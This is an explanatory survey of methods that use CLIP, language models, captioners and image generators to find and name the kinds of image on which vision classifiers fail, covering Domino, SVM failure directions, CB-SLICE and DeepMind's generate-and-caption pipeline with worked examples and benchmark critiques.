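# Finding the failures of vision models with language models, image editors and CLIP

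## Vision model failures and how language is used to look for them

Language-based failure discovery methods search for the kinds of picture on which a vision model goes wrong and describe them in words. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier can have high average accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly, and still fail regularly on one kind of picture. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, found an example in ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. On pictures from an image generator, it mistook flies for bees 0.72% of the time when the fly was on a flower, compared with 0.0014% for flies in general.

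The word "flowers" came from captions that a second model wrote for the misclassified pictures, and nobody had told the system to look for flowers. In this kind of work, the audited model is the one whose failures researchers are looking for, here ResNet-50. An auditing model is any model they use in the search, here the image generator and the caption writer.

### Why average accuracy hides failures

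Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of flies, and in 50 of them the fly is on a flower. A classifier that gets 890 of the other 950 right, but only 30 of the 50, scores 92% on flies. That score doesn't show that the classifier does worse when the fly is on a flower. A slice is a group of images that share a characteristic, such as flies on flowers, and an error slice is one on which the model underperforms. Accuracy on this slice would be easy to compute if the test set recorded which photographs contain flowers, but most test sets record little beyond the class of the main object.

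*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an early and serious failure in a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images for drains and scored the model on cases with and without one, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of sick from healthy. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients already being treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger.

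A chest drain is a shortcut for this model, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. Such cues are also called spurious features. The standard example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on cows at the beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy example to explain why ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the positions changed. A test set split off at random from the training data has the same arrangement of stars and moons, or cows and grass, so a model that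 relies on the shortcut scores as well as one that recognises the object.

Shortcuts are only one cause of error slices. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two others: kinds of image that are rare in the training data, and kinds that annotators often labelled wrongly. Some images are also hard because the object is small, blurred or partly out of sight.

Slice discovery is the task of finding error slices in data that has no labels for the characteristic the images share. Low accuracy alone is a poor guide, since any twenty misclassified images form a group with zero accuracy. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also ask for coherence, meaning that the images in a slice share one concept that people recognise. If a slice is coherent, as with "flies on flowers", an engineer can act on it by collecting more such photographs.

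### What counts as a failure mode

A failure mode is a describable kind of image on which the audited model errs much more often than usual. Wiles and colleagues put this as a comparison of two failure rates. Let f be the classifier, y the true class, x an image and z a description in words:

P( f(x) ≠ y | z, y ) > P( f(x) ≠ y | y )

The left side is the probability of a wrong label on images of class y that fit the description z, and the right side is that probability over all images of class y. When y is "fly" and z is "it is on a flower", the inequality holds for ResNet-50 on the generated pictures.

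The inequality sets no minimum difference, so any small random difference would satisfy it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, use the performance gap, which is accuracy on the whole class minus accuracy on the slice, and accept a failure only when the gap exceeds a threshold τ. In the invented fly example, the gap is 92% minus 60%, or 32 percentage points, well above a threshold of 20. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare the slice with all images outside it and require a margin of 10 points in their experiments. The choice of comparison matters little for a slice of 50 images in 1,000, but it matters a good deal when the slice makes up most of the class, because the slice then lowers the average it is compared with.

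Any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue against fixed thresholds because error rates vary a lot between kinds of image. Their method for object detectors, *GH-ESD*, developed at Apple, instead tests whether errors become more frequent as images fit the description more closely.

### What each auditing model does

CLIP is the most common auditing model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One part of CLIP converts a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and another part converts a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both parts so that a picture and its own text receive similar lists. According to OpenAI's announcement page, *CLIP*, the model is trained to pick which of 32,768 randomly chosen text snippets actually accompanied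 a given picture.

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two embeddings are. It treats each embedding as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two, so arrows pointing in the same direction score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. To sort dogs from cats, a user compares a photograph with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the phrase with the higher score. Because pictures and phrases share one space, cosine similarity can also rank photographs by how well they match the phrase "a fly on a flower", group similar photographs, or find the phrase closest to a whole group.

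CLIP's limitations affect what a search can find. OpenAI reported that the original model did little better than random guessing at counting objects and at judging how near a car is, that it struggled with fine distinctions such as flower species, and that its answers could change with the wording of the phrase. The main object in an image also tends to dominate its embedding, so photographs of poodles land beside other poodles whatever the background. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) deal with this by subtracting the class's average embedding from each image's. In their photographs of 93 dog breeds, the embeddings no longer clustered by breed after the subtraction, which made it possible to find groups such as dogs in snow or dogs lying on furniture.

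CLIP scores text it is given but does not generate any. A captioner generates a description of an image, such as "a fly in focus on a yellow flower". Newer chat models that accept images can describe several at once and name what they have in common. CLIP and these chat models are vision-language models, which take in both images and text.

A large language model works only with text. Researchers use it to list conditions that might make a vision model fail, condense hundreds of captions into a few recurring themes, or change one detail in a caption. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give a language model a short description of the task "detect bicycles", and it may list conditions such as a bicycle at night or a bicycle lying on the ground.

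The remaining two models make pictures. A text-to-image generator produces a new picture from a description. A text-guided editor changes an existing picture to fit an edited description, such as "a fly on a flower" in place of "a fly on a leaf". The edited picture is a counterfactual image, a copy in which one attribute or the context has changed and the rest is meant to stay the same.

### Where the test images come from

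Both failure rates in the definition refer to all images of a kind. Nobody has all of those images, so researchers estimate the rates from a sample, which can come from four places.

- The existing test set offers real photographs with labels already attached, but it may hold only a handful of flies on flowers, or none.
- Retrieval from a web collection reaches many more real photographs, including unusual scenes, but somebody must check that each one fits the description and shows the right class.
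- Generation from text supplies any scene that a prompt can describe, in any quantity, but in the proportions that the generator happens to produce.
- Editing a real photograph keeps most of the scene fixed, so that a changed prediction points to the edited detail, but the editor may alter more than the new description asks for.

Measured failure rates can depend heavily on whether the test images are real or generated. Wiles and colleagues found that ResNet-50 failed on 8% of real ImageNet test photographs of flies but on only about 0.5% of generated ones, probably because the generator produces more typical flies. Comparing flies on flowers from one source with flies in general from the other would therefore reveal very little about the effect of the flowers. Generators also distort how common some features are. Of 100 generated crayfish, 9 were blue, while only about one in 10,000 real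 crayfish is blue.

Testing hypotheses on real photographs takes manual work. Johnson and colleagues checked 180 hypotheses about an object detector, each a sentence describing a group of images on which it was expected to do badly. For each hypothesis, they ranked photographs by CLIP similarity to the sentence, looked through the top of the list and kept up to 40 that matched. This human check removes wrong matches but cannot recover matching photographs that CLIP ranked too low for anyone to look at.

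### Two orders of search

All the systems propose a kind of image that may cause failures, obtain images of that kind, test the audited model on them, and describe the result in words. The order of these steps differs between systems. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) sorts earlier methods by this order into "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice".

The first approach starts with the model's errors and describes them in words afterwards. Researchers run the audited model on a set of images, group the images by similarity, and then look for what the images in a low-scoring group have in common. Domino groups them with a mixture model, a statistical method for dividing data into overlapping clusters. Alblas and colleagues cluster all the test images, whether the classifier was right or wrong, and show a collage of ten images from each cluster to a chat model, which returns five descriptive words.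 On 887 dog photographs, this produced nine clusters and left 469 images unclustered. The classifier's overall accuracy was 90%, but it was 71% in a cluster that the chat model described by its cluttered backgrounds, blur and varied lighting. That cluster had only 14 images, so the classifier made four mistakes where one or two would be expected. With nine clusters to compare, a gap this size could be chance, so it needs further testing.

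The second approach describes groups of images in words before measuring the model's accuracy on them, which makes the groups coherent. Chen and colleagues have a GPT model list attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, with possible values for each, and then tag every test image. An algorithm searches the combinations of tags for those with low accuracy, skipping any with fewer than 10 images. But the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of attributes, and tags do not easily express relations such as one object hiding another. Zhang and colleagues therefore use whole sentences, and have a vision-language model score how well each object in a picture fits each sentence.

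Grouping images before naming the groups can produce slices that no phrase fits. Chen and colleagues cite automatic descriptions such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Naming the groups first limits the search to the listed names, so if the language model never proposes "on a flower", the search will miss the failure with the fly.

With either order, the resulting description is a failure hypothesis that still has to be tested on new images. Testing matters most when a method has selected images because the model got them wrong, since their error rate is then high by construction. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a detector for self-driving cars that misses some stop signs in snow. The misses may all show snow even though the detector finds most snowy stop signs. A company that sends its cars north to collect more snow photographs would then be solving the wrong problem.

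### Shared shortcuts and unnamed failures

Nearly every step above uses a model trained on web images, and the audited model was often trained on them too. Geirhos and colleagues note that very large datasets still contain shortcut opportunities, so the auditing models can learn shortcuts despite the size of their training sets. Suppose CLIP and a classifier both rely on grass to recognise cows. CLIP will then give a photo of a cow on a beach a low similarity to the phrase "a photo of a cow", and retrieval will tend to leave out the photographs on which the classifier fails. A generator can cause the opposite error. If it draws a bee when the prompt asks for a fly on a flower, the classifier correctly answers "bee" and the experiment counts a failure. How often the auditing models' own shortcuts distort the results in this way is the first of two open questions about all these methods.

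Methods that search with language may miss failures that nobody can put into words. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that captions limit their search to failures that language can explain. Some known shortcuts are patterns of fine detail that people can hardly see. In medical imaging, performance can also drop because of how a machine recorded the image, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information that hospitals have on file. Grouping images by similarity needs no words at the start, but it may miss some of these failures too. Training pushes deep networks to ignore nuisance variation, so differences in how an image was taken may leave little trace in the embeddings that the method clusters (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026).

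Sometimes a method finds a group of images that a model handles badly, but its description of the group misses what the images share. Alblas and colleagues applied their method to frames from three videos of military vehicles in Ukraine. The classifier was right 44% of the time in one cluster and at least 79% of the time in every other. The chat model described the low-accuracy cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". It did not mention that nearly all of the cluster's images came from a single video with low-quality footage.

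## Domino: grouping a classifier's errors with CLIP and naming the groups

Domino is a slice discovery method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed at Stanford University. It takes a trained classifier, a set of labelled images held back from training, and a long list of phrases. It returns groups of images on which the classifier does badly and names each group with a phrase from the list. Domino needs only predictions from the classifier, so it also works on models available only through an online interface.

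### How Domino groups the images

Domino first turns each image into a CLIP embedding. It compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the images vary most. CLIP represents ordinary photographs well but is likely to do poorly on X-rays, so Domino trains similar embedding models on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. It does the same for EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, using neurologists' reports.

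The next step is to cluster the embeddings. An ordinary Gaussian mixture model gives each cluster a centre and a spread. Applied to CLIP embeddings, it would put photographs of flies on flowers together whether or not the classifier got them right. Domino's error-aware mixture model adds two frequency tables to each cluster, one for the true labels of its images and one for the classifier's predictions. It then chooses the clusters that maximise this log-likelihood:

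ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sᵢ = j) · P(eᵢ | Sᵢ = j) · P(yᵢ | Sᵢ = j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sᵢ = j)^γ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its true label, ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction and Sᵢ is the cluster the image belongs to. For each cluster j, the formula multiplies the cluster's share of the images by how well the image's embedding, label and prediction fit that cluster. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count compared with the embedding.

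Domino finds the clusters with expectation-maximisation, a standard fitting procedure that repeats two steps. It estimates how likely each image is to belong to each cluster, then recomputes each cluster's centre, spread and frequency tables from the images that probably belong to it.

A small example shows what γ does. Suppose a classifier has labelled a photograph of a fly as a bee, and the photograph's embedding lies equally near two clusters, A and B. The clusters have the same size and spread and contain the same share of flies. The classifier's prediction is "bee" with probability 0.8 in cluster A and 0.1 in cluster B. The probability that the photograph belongs to A is then

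0.8^γ / (0.8^γ + 0.1^γ)

With γ = 0, the prediction has no effect and the probability that the photograph is in A is 0.5. With γ = 1, it is 0.89. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which makes it nearly 1.

A γ of 10 can make sense because the embedding term is a product over as many as 128 dimensions. If the photograph fitted B better than A by a factor of just 1.18 in every dimension, those factors would multiply to more than a billion. That would narrowly outweigh the effect of the prediction, and the photograph would go to B. The team recommends lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does not underperform on them.

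The final clusters also depend on where they start. Clusters that started from the embeddings alone mixed different kinds of error with correct predictions. Domino therefore starts each cluster from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts images by true label and predicted label. One cluster might start with images of flies misclassified as bees, and another with images of flies classified correctly.

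The model fits 25 clusters, many of which contain mostly correct predictions. Domino keeps the clusters whose true and predicted label frequencies differ most. Suppose 90% of a cluster's images are flies and 10% are bees, but the classifier answers "fly" for 40% and "bee" for 60%. The frequencies differ by 0.5 for each label, for a total of 1. This measure can miss errors that cancel out. If half of a cluster were flies and half were bees, and the classifier swapped every one, the total would be zero even though every prediction was wrong. Domino makes such mixtures unlikely by starting each cluster from a single cell of the confusion matrix.

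### How Domino names a group

To name a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. It subtracts the class average because the main object dominates a CLIP embedding.

Suppose, for example, that embeddings had only two numbers, one for how much an image resembles "fly" and one for "flower". The slice average is (0.9, 0.4) and the average over all flies is (0.9, 0.05). Matching the slice average directly would give the name "fly". Subtracting the average over all flies leaves (0, 0.35), which best matches "flower".

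Domino can only name a group with a phrase from its list. For photographs of faces, Eyuboglu and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps in about thirty templates, such as "a photo of a person" followed by two missing words, and kept 10,000 phrases. For ImageNet, they put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". That list contains "flower" but not "a fly on a flower", so Domino cannot use it to name a relation between two objects. For X-rays they used 159,830 physicians' reports, and for EEGs they used 41,258.

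### Testing on planted failures

Few datasets label their slices, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created test settings with known error slices. From existing collections, they built training sets that should make a classifier less accurate on a chosen slice, trained a classifier on each, and kept the cases where accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on that slice. This gave 1,235 settings, of which 984 used photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 EEGs.

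They planted three kinds of slice:

- For a rare slice, they reduced one subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class, so the model had few examples to learn from.
- For a correlation slice, they selected images so that the label went together with some other attribute. The error slice consists of the images where the two disagree, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain.
- For a noisy-label slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of the images in one subclass.

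A trained classifier may also fail on slices that nobody planted. If a method finds one of these, the benchmark counts it as a miss even though the failure is real. The Domino paper therefore adds settings with simulated models, which draw their predictions at random. On photographs, the simulated model is right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% of the time outside it, so no other describable group should stand out. These settings are less realistic, because the simulated errors depend only on a picture's class and slice.

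The score is precision-at-10, which takes the ten images most strongly associated with a discovered slice and measures the share that belong to the planted slice. When a method returns several slices, the benchmark uses the one that matches best. This makes the score somewhat generous, because an engineer with an unlabelled dataset would not know which slice that was. The score also covers only ten images, so the rest of the slice could be a mix of unrelated images.

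Domino found 36% of the 1,235 planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed the rest even though the failures were large and had known causes. In some of those cases it may have found a real slice that nobody planted, but the benchmark does not measure how often. Eyuboglu and colleagues caution that a tool like Domino could give people a false sense of security about models that still fail on slices it did not find.

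### What CLIP and the mixture model contributed

To see how much CLIP helped, the team kept the clustering step fixed and changed the embedding. The main comparison was with BiT, a large network trained on images without text. On photographs, CLIP reached an average precision of 0.57 with simulated models, 0.09 higher than BiT, but the two did equally well with trained models. Embeddings that also use text had a clearer advantage on EEGs. They scored 0.70 with simulated models, against 0.53 for an embedding trained on the signals alone, and also did better with trained models.

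CLIP's link to language made it possible to name the groups, since BiT cannot compare a picture with a phrase. For real classifiers on photographs, that link did not improve the grouping.

Both embeddings beat the audited classifier's internal features, which earlier methods often clustered, by nearly 15 points. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices. A model that relies on a shortcut has to represent it somewhere, so its own features can separate images with the cue from images without it.

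The team then kept the embedding the same and compared clustering methods. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, the error-aware mixture model scored 0.64, about twice the score of the next best method, GEORGE, which clusters the images of each class separately. On correlation slices, a much simpler baseline scored highest by returning the cells of the confusion matrix as its slices, without using the images.

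The way the team built the correlation slices helps explain this result. If a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, its false alarms are mostly healthy lungs with drains, and its missed cases are mostly collapsed lungs without drains. Those two cells of the table are already close to the planted slice. Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings (57%), so the baseline has an advantage on most of the benchmark. They are also the shortcut cases, which often motivate this kind of search. However, the baseline doesn't identify what the missed cases have in common, so an engineer would still have to look through them.

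Eyuboglu and colleagues also checked Domino's phrases in the photograph settings, counting a phrase as correct if it was the planted slice's name or a dictionary synonym. Domino ranked a correct name first in 34.7% of rare settings, 41.0% of correlation settings and 39.0% of noisy-label settings. Guessing from a list of thousands of phrases would almost never succeed. But a correct name appeared in Domino's top ten in only 49% to 57% of settings.

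These names come from tidy categories and attributes that the datasets already record. Later work found Domino's phrases poor on stronger models, and Johnson and colleagues tested with people whether its slices are useful. The Domino team warned that biases in the embeddings could hide failures on some groups.

### Failures as a direction in the embedding space

Clustering is not the only way to use an embedding space. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a single direction that leads from images the classifier gets right to images it gets wrong. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat boundary. The points are the CLIP embeddings of held-out images, and the SVM predicts whether the audited model will label each one correctly. It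 minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(w · eᵢ + b))

where cᵢ is +1 if the audited model got image i right and −1 if it got it wrong. The first term favours a wide margin between the two sets, the second penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary, and C sets the balance. Afterwards, w · e + b gives every image a score. Strongly negative scores mark images that look like the model's typical mistakes, and the vector w gives the direction.

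A flat boundary is useful because it can capture only simple patterns. Jain and colleagues trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on a dataset with four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The model learned to rely on gender. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely errors. Based on the accuracies the paper reports for each group, they made up only about 70% of the model's actual errors. The flagged images therefore showed the model's reliance on gender more clearly than its actual errors did, because the SVMs ignored one-off mistakes that no simple rule fits.

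The SVM's score for predicting errors on held-out images also measures how systematic the failure is. The score rose when the team introduced stronger correlations between age and gender. A user can therefore check which classes have a consistent failure before interpreting the failures.

To name a direction, Jain and colleagues subtract the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", from the embedding of each specific caption, scale the difference to length 1 and score it with the SVM. They take the caption with the most negative score as the description of the failure. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. In each broad class they removed 75% of the training images of one subclass, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption naming the depleted subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes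 and in the top two in 95%. This is an easier test than picking from Domino's thousands of phrases, because there are only five captions to choose from and guessing would put the right one first 20% of the time.

The captions can also mislead. For old faces, the top caption for the errors was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". Gender is the right shortcut, but the misclassified people were old women. The direction points towards whatever makes an old face look young to the model, and the caption describes an extreme of that direction rather than the actual images.

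Jain and colleagues also ran Domino on this dataset. Its suggestions included "a photo of tina turner" and "a photo of a satisfied man", which also point to gender but are odder and more specific. The SVM method had an advantage, though, because the team built its candidate captions from attributes that annotators had already recorded for these faces, plus words for age and gender. The SVM method's main weakness is that it finds only one direction per class, while Domino can return several slices.

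Jain and colleagues also found that their method works with features other than CLIP's. Features from Inception, an image network trained on ImageNet, worked only slightly worse, but the audited model's own features worked poorly. The model had fitted its training data perfectly, so it may have memorised the few old women in that data and given them features far from those of old women in new photographs. An SVM trained on the model's features mostly reproduced the model's own confidence.

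This differs from what Eyuboglu and colleagues found on correlation slices, where the model's own features did nearly as well as CLIP's. Jain and colleagues used one face dataset and a model with almost no training errors, while Eyuboglu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of settings. The difference in results may depend on how completely the model has memorised its training data.

In chest X-rays with no planted failure, the method found a pattern in how the images were taken. The model looked for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among patients without it, 38% of the X-rays were taken from front to back, a position often used for patients too ill to stand. These X-rays made up 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images that the SVM flagged. In this case the team found the explanation themselves, by noticing that the most strongly flagged images were blurrier and darker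 and then checking the recorded position.

### Testing a classifier with text instead of images

Domino and the SVM method both need images on which the model fails. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to test a common kind of classifier, a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image embeddings, without any images. CLIP embeds text in the same space as images, so the linear layer also accepts the embedding of a phrase. For example, someone can enter "a photo of a landbird on water" and check whether the classifier predicts "landbird".

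The substitution doesn't work automatically, because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. A phrase and a matching photograph point in related directions but differ by an offset. Suppose this offset is roughly the same vector g for every pair, so that a phrase's embedding is t = e + g, where e is the embedding of a matching photograph. For a linear classifier with weights w and constant b, the phrase's score is then

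w · t + b = (w · e + b) + w · g

The phrase and the photograph get the same score if w · g is zero, which means the classifier's score doesn't change along the direction that separates text from images.

For example, suppose a score above zero means "waterbird", and a photograph of a landbird on water wrongly scores 0.4. If w · g is zero, the phrase also scores 0.4 and reveals the failure. If w · g is −0.6, the phrase scores −0.2 and is classified as "landbird", which hides the failure. But if g is constant, every phrase's score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of phrases from most to least like a waterbird stays correct even when the classifications are wrong. Subtracting the average image embedding from all images and the average text embedding from all phrases removes a constant offset.

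The same algebra explains why Domino and the SVM method can match images with phrases despite the offset. Domino scores each phrase against the difference between two image averages, so a constant offset adds the same number to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the SVM method, Jain and colleagues subtract one caption's embedding from another's, which cancels the offset.

The approach applies only to classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input, so it cannot test an ordinary ResNet-50. It also assumes that the embedding of a phrase varies in the same way as the embeddings of matching photographs, which is doubtful for things CLIP represents badly, such as the number of objects. It outputs the classifier's prediction for a sentence rather than an error rate on images, so the result is a hypothesis about where the classifier fails.

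### Later methods and CB-SLICE

Newer systems have overtaken Domino, though researchers still use it as a baseline. Some change the grouping step. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure coherence from the geometry of the data, without attribute labels, and search directly for groups with both high error and high coherence. Their method does not name the groups. Other systems replace Domino's fixed phrase list with language models. HiBug2, by Chen and colleagues, does this by generating attributes suited to the task.

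Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that all these language-based methods get their group names from a separate model, such as CLIP, which has no access to how the audited model reached its answer. A phrase can therefore fit a group of images well and still have nothing to do with why the classifier failed on them. CB-SLICE avoids this by working only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts, such as "medium size", "black bill" or "lake", and then predict the label from those predictions alone.

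CB-SLICE uses only the images the model misclassified. For each one, it switches each concept off and on and measures how much the predicted label changes, weighting each change by the probability the model gave that value. It keeps the ten most influential concepts for each class, and a mixture model then clusters the errors by their scores on those concepts. Training also favors clusters whose images share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts, an idea borrowed from Domino. CB-SLICE names each slice after the concepts that would most change an image's membership in the slice if their predicted values changed.

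CB-SLICE can give a more precise diagnosis than a phrase. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. A typical search would report that landbirds on water are a problem. CB-SLICE found that many of these errors involved landbirds that the model wrongly judged to be medium-sized. In the data, 94% of birds labelled medium-sized are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone does not explain the errors.

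CB-SLICE also separates two causes of error that look the same in the model's final answer. In a test where the model adds two handwritten digits, one slice contained images where it misread a 3 as a 2, which calls for more varied examples of that digit. In another slice, the model read both digits correctly as 2 but gave the sum as 5, because it had seen few pairs of twos in training.

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with earlier methods on four datasets with known error slices. The table gives results for models that learned the concepts and labels together. Precision-at-10 means the same as in Domino's tests. Purity is the share of all images in the best-matching slice that belong to the known error slice.

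| Dataset | Domino, precision-at-10 | CB-SLICE, precision-at-10 | Domino, purity | CB-SLICE, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (digit pairs) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

When the team trained the concept and label stages one after the other, CB-SLICE again had the higher precision on all four datasets (0.78 to 0.72 on Waterbirds), though GEORGE matched it on MetaShift. Domino's purity scores support the concern about judging a slice by ten images. On Waterbirds, more than half of the top ten images in Domino's slice were correct, compared with only about a quarter of the whole slice.

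The purity comparison somewhat favors CB-SLICE, because it clusters only the errors. Domino clusters every image, including those classified correctly, and the known error slices make up only about 5% of the Waterbirds validation images. Going by the paper's reported accuracies, the jointly trained model made roughly 95 errors on Waterbirds, and about half of them came from the known slices. Splitting those errors by true class, as the confusion-matrix baseline would, gives an average purity of about 0.53, compared with 0.24 for Domino and 0.76 for CB-SLICE. CB-SLICE does add something, then, but less than the table suggests. Konforti and colleagues did not include the confusion-matrix baseline, although it had beaten Domino on correlation slices.

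Domino also had fewer slices than CB-SLICE on Waterbirds, 4 compared with 10. The team chose Domino's number with a general-purpose clustering score. Smaller slices tend to be purer, and CB-SLICE's slices averaged about ten images, with 95 errors split among 10 slices.

A larger limitation is that CB-SLICE cannot audit an existing classifier directly. The user has to convert it into a concept bottleneck model or train a new one, and the resulting model may fail differently. On MetaShift, an ordinary network classified 76% of dogs indoors correctly, while two concept bottleneck models classified 48% and 42% correctly. On Waterbirds, accuracy on waterbirds over land was 75% for the ordinary network and 48% and 64% for the bottleneck models. A search on the new model could therefore find failures that are much milder in the original or absent from it.

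The method also needs labels for every concept, and it can only describe failures using those concepts. For Waterbirds, the concepts were 112 bird attributes that people had already annotated, plus four backgrounds. MetaShift had no such annotations, so the concept labels for each image came from CLIP. On that dataset, the model's concepts, and the names that CB-SLICE builds from them, still depend on CLIP.

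## Generating photographs and captioning the misclassified ones

Domino and the SVM method can only find failures in the photographs they are given. Wiles and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, avoided this limit by generating the photographs. They used Imagen, Google's text-to-image generator, to produce pictures of a class and Flamingo, DeepMind's vision-language model, to caption the ones the classifier got wrong. They then used the captions as prompts for new pictures, to test whether the classifier makes more errors than usual on the scenes described.

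### How the pipeline works

The search starts with a class name such as "fly", which a program turns into the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The word in brackets comes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Imagen generates pictures from this prompt, and the share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate. The team counts only gross errors, which in the main experiments means that none of the classifier's three most likely labels is the true class or a close relative in WordNet. Mistaking a crayfish for a lobster therefore does not count.

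The next step sorts the failures by wrong label, which separates flies mistaken for bees from flies mistaken for anything else. Within each label, it groups pictures with similar features in a pretrained network. The grouping is optional and mainly saves computation, because every caption needs its own batch of new pictures. A bad grouping can make the search miss a failure but not report a false one, because a later step tests every caption.

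To get detailed captions, the team shows Flamingo three example pictures with handwritten descriptions in short sentences. Flamingo then has to continue the original prompt, so the caption keeps the true class. For one picture of a fly, it added that the fly was in focus on a yellow flower and that the background was blurred and green.

A group of pictures needs a single caption, so the pipeline pools the sentences from all its captions and picks the one that fits the whole group best:

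s₁ = argmaxₛ Πₓ P(s | x, y)

Here x runs over the pictures in the group, y is the true class, and P is the probability that Flamingo gives to sentence s as a description of picture x. Suppose "it is on a yellow flower" has probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for three pictures, and "its wings are spread" has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. The products are 0.12 and about 0.04, so the pipeline picks the flower sentence even though the other fits two of the pictures better. It then adds more sentences in the same way, up to a fixed number.

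The resulting caption is a failure hypothesis. Imagen generates a new batch of pictures from it, and the team keeps the caption if the classifier fails on this batch more often than on the baseline pictures. The caption was not based on the new pictures, so their error rate is not high by construction.

A four-sentence caption doesn't show which detail matters, so the last step tests each sentence separately with the original prompt, then drops adjectives from the most promising one. For the fly, this reduced the caption to "it is on a flower". Users can also write their own variants and test them the same way.

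### Flies, crayfish and Persian cats

The team chose three classes at random and, for each one, picked a wrong label to search for by hand. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. "Any error" is the overall failure rate, and "this error" is the rate at which the model gave the chosen wrong label.

| Class and mistake | Detail found | Any error, without and with the detail | This error, without and with the detail | Ratio for this error |
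|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly labelled as bee | on a flower | 0.48%, 4.11% | 0.0014%, 0.72% | 497 |
| Crayfish labelled as chainlink fence | in a net | 0.93%, 6.31% | 0.00047%, 1.73% | 3,721 |
| Persian cat labelled as snow leopard | green background | 0.11%, 0.64% | 0.00022%, 0.0032% | 14 |

The classifier uses the flower as a shortcut for "bee". The crayfish result may also have a second cause. The picture contains something like a fence, and a classifier that must give one label has to choose which object is the subject. The classifier confused Persian cats with wild animals more often when the cats were outdoors. Snow leopard was still a rare mistake, since the classifier labeled the cat a lynx in 87% of the baseline failures on cats.

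None of these gaps is large in absolute terms. The biggest increase in the overall failure rate is 5.4 percentage points, for crayfish in a net, whereas Domino required a gap of 10 points before accepting a planted slice.

The error rate rose 497-fold but stayed below 1% because it started so low. ResNet-50 labelled about one fly in 70,000 as a bee without the flower, and about one in 140 with it. ImageNet's standard test set has 50 photographs per class, so even if every fly in it were on a flower, the model would mislabel fewer than one as a bee on average at this rate.

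Measuring such rare errors takes many pictures. The team generated pictures until 20 showed the mistake, which took 1.4 million pictures of flies in general but only 2,800 of flies on flowers. The baseline for snow leopards took 9.1 million, the most of any row. Because 20 errors is still a small count, a rough calculation can only place the fly ratio between about 270 and 920.

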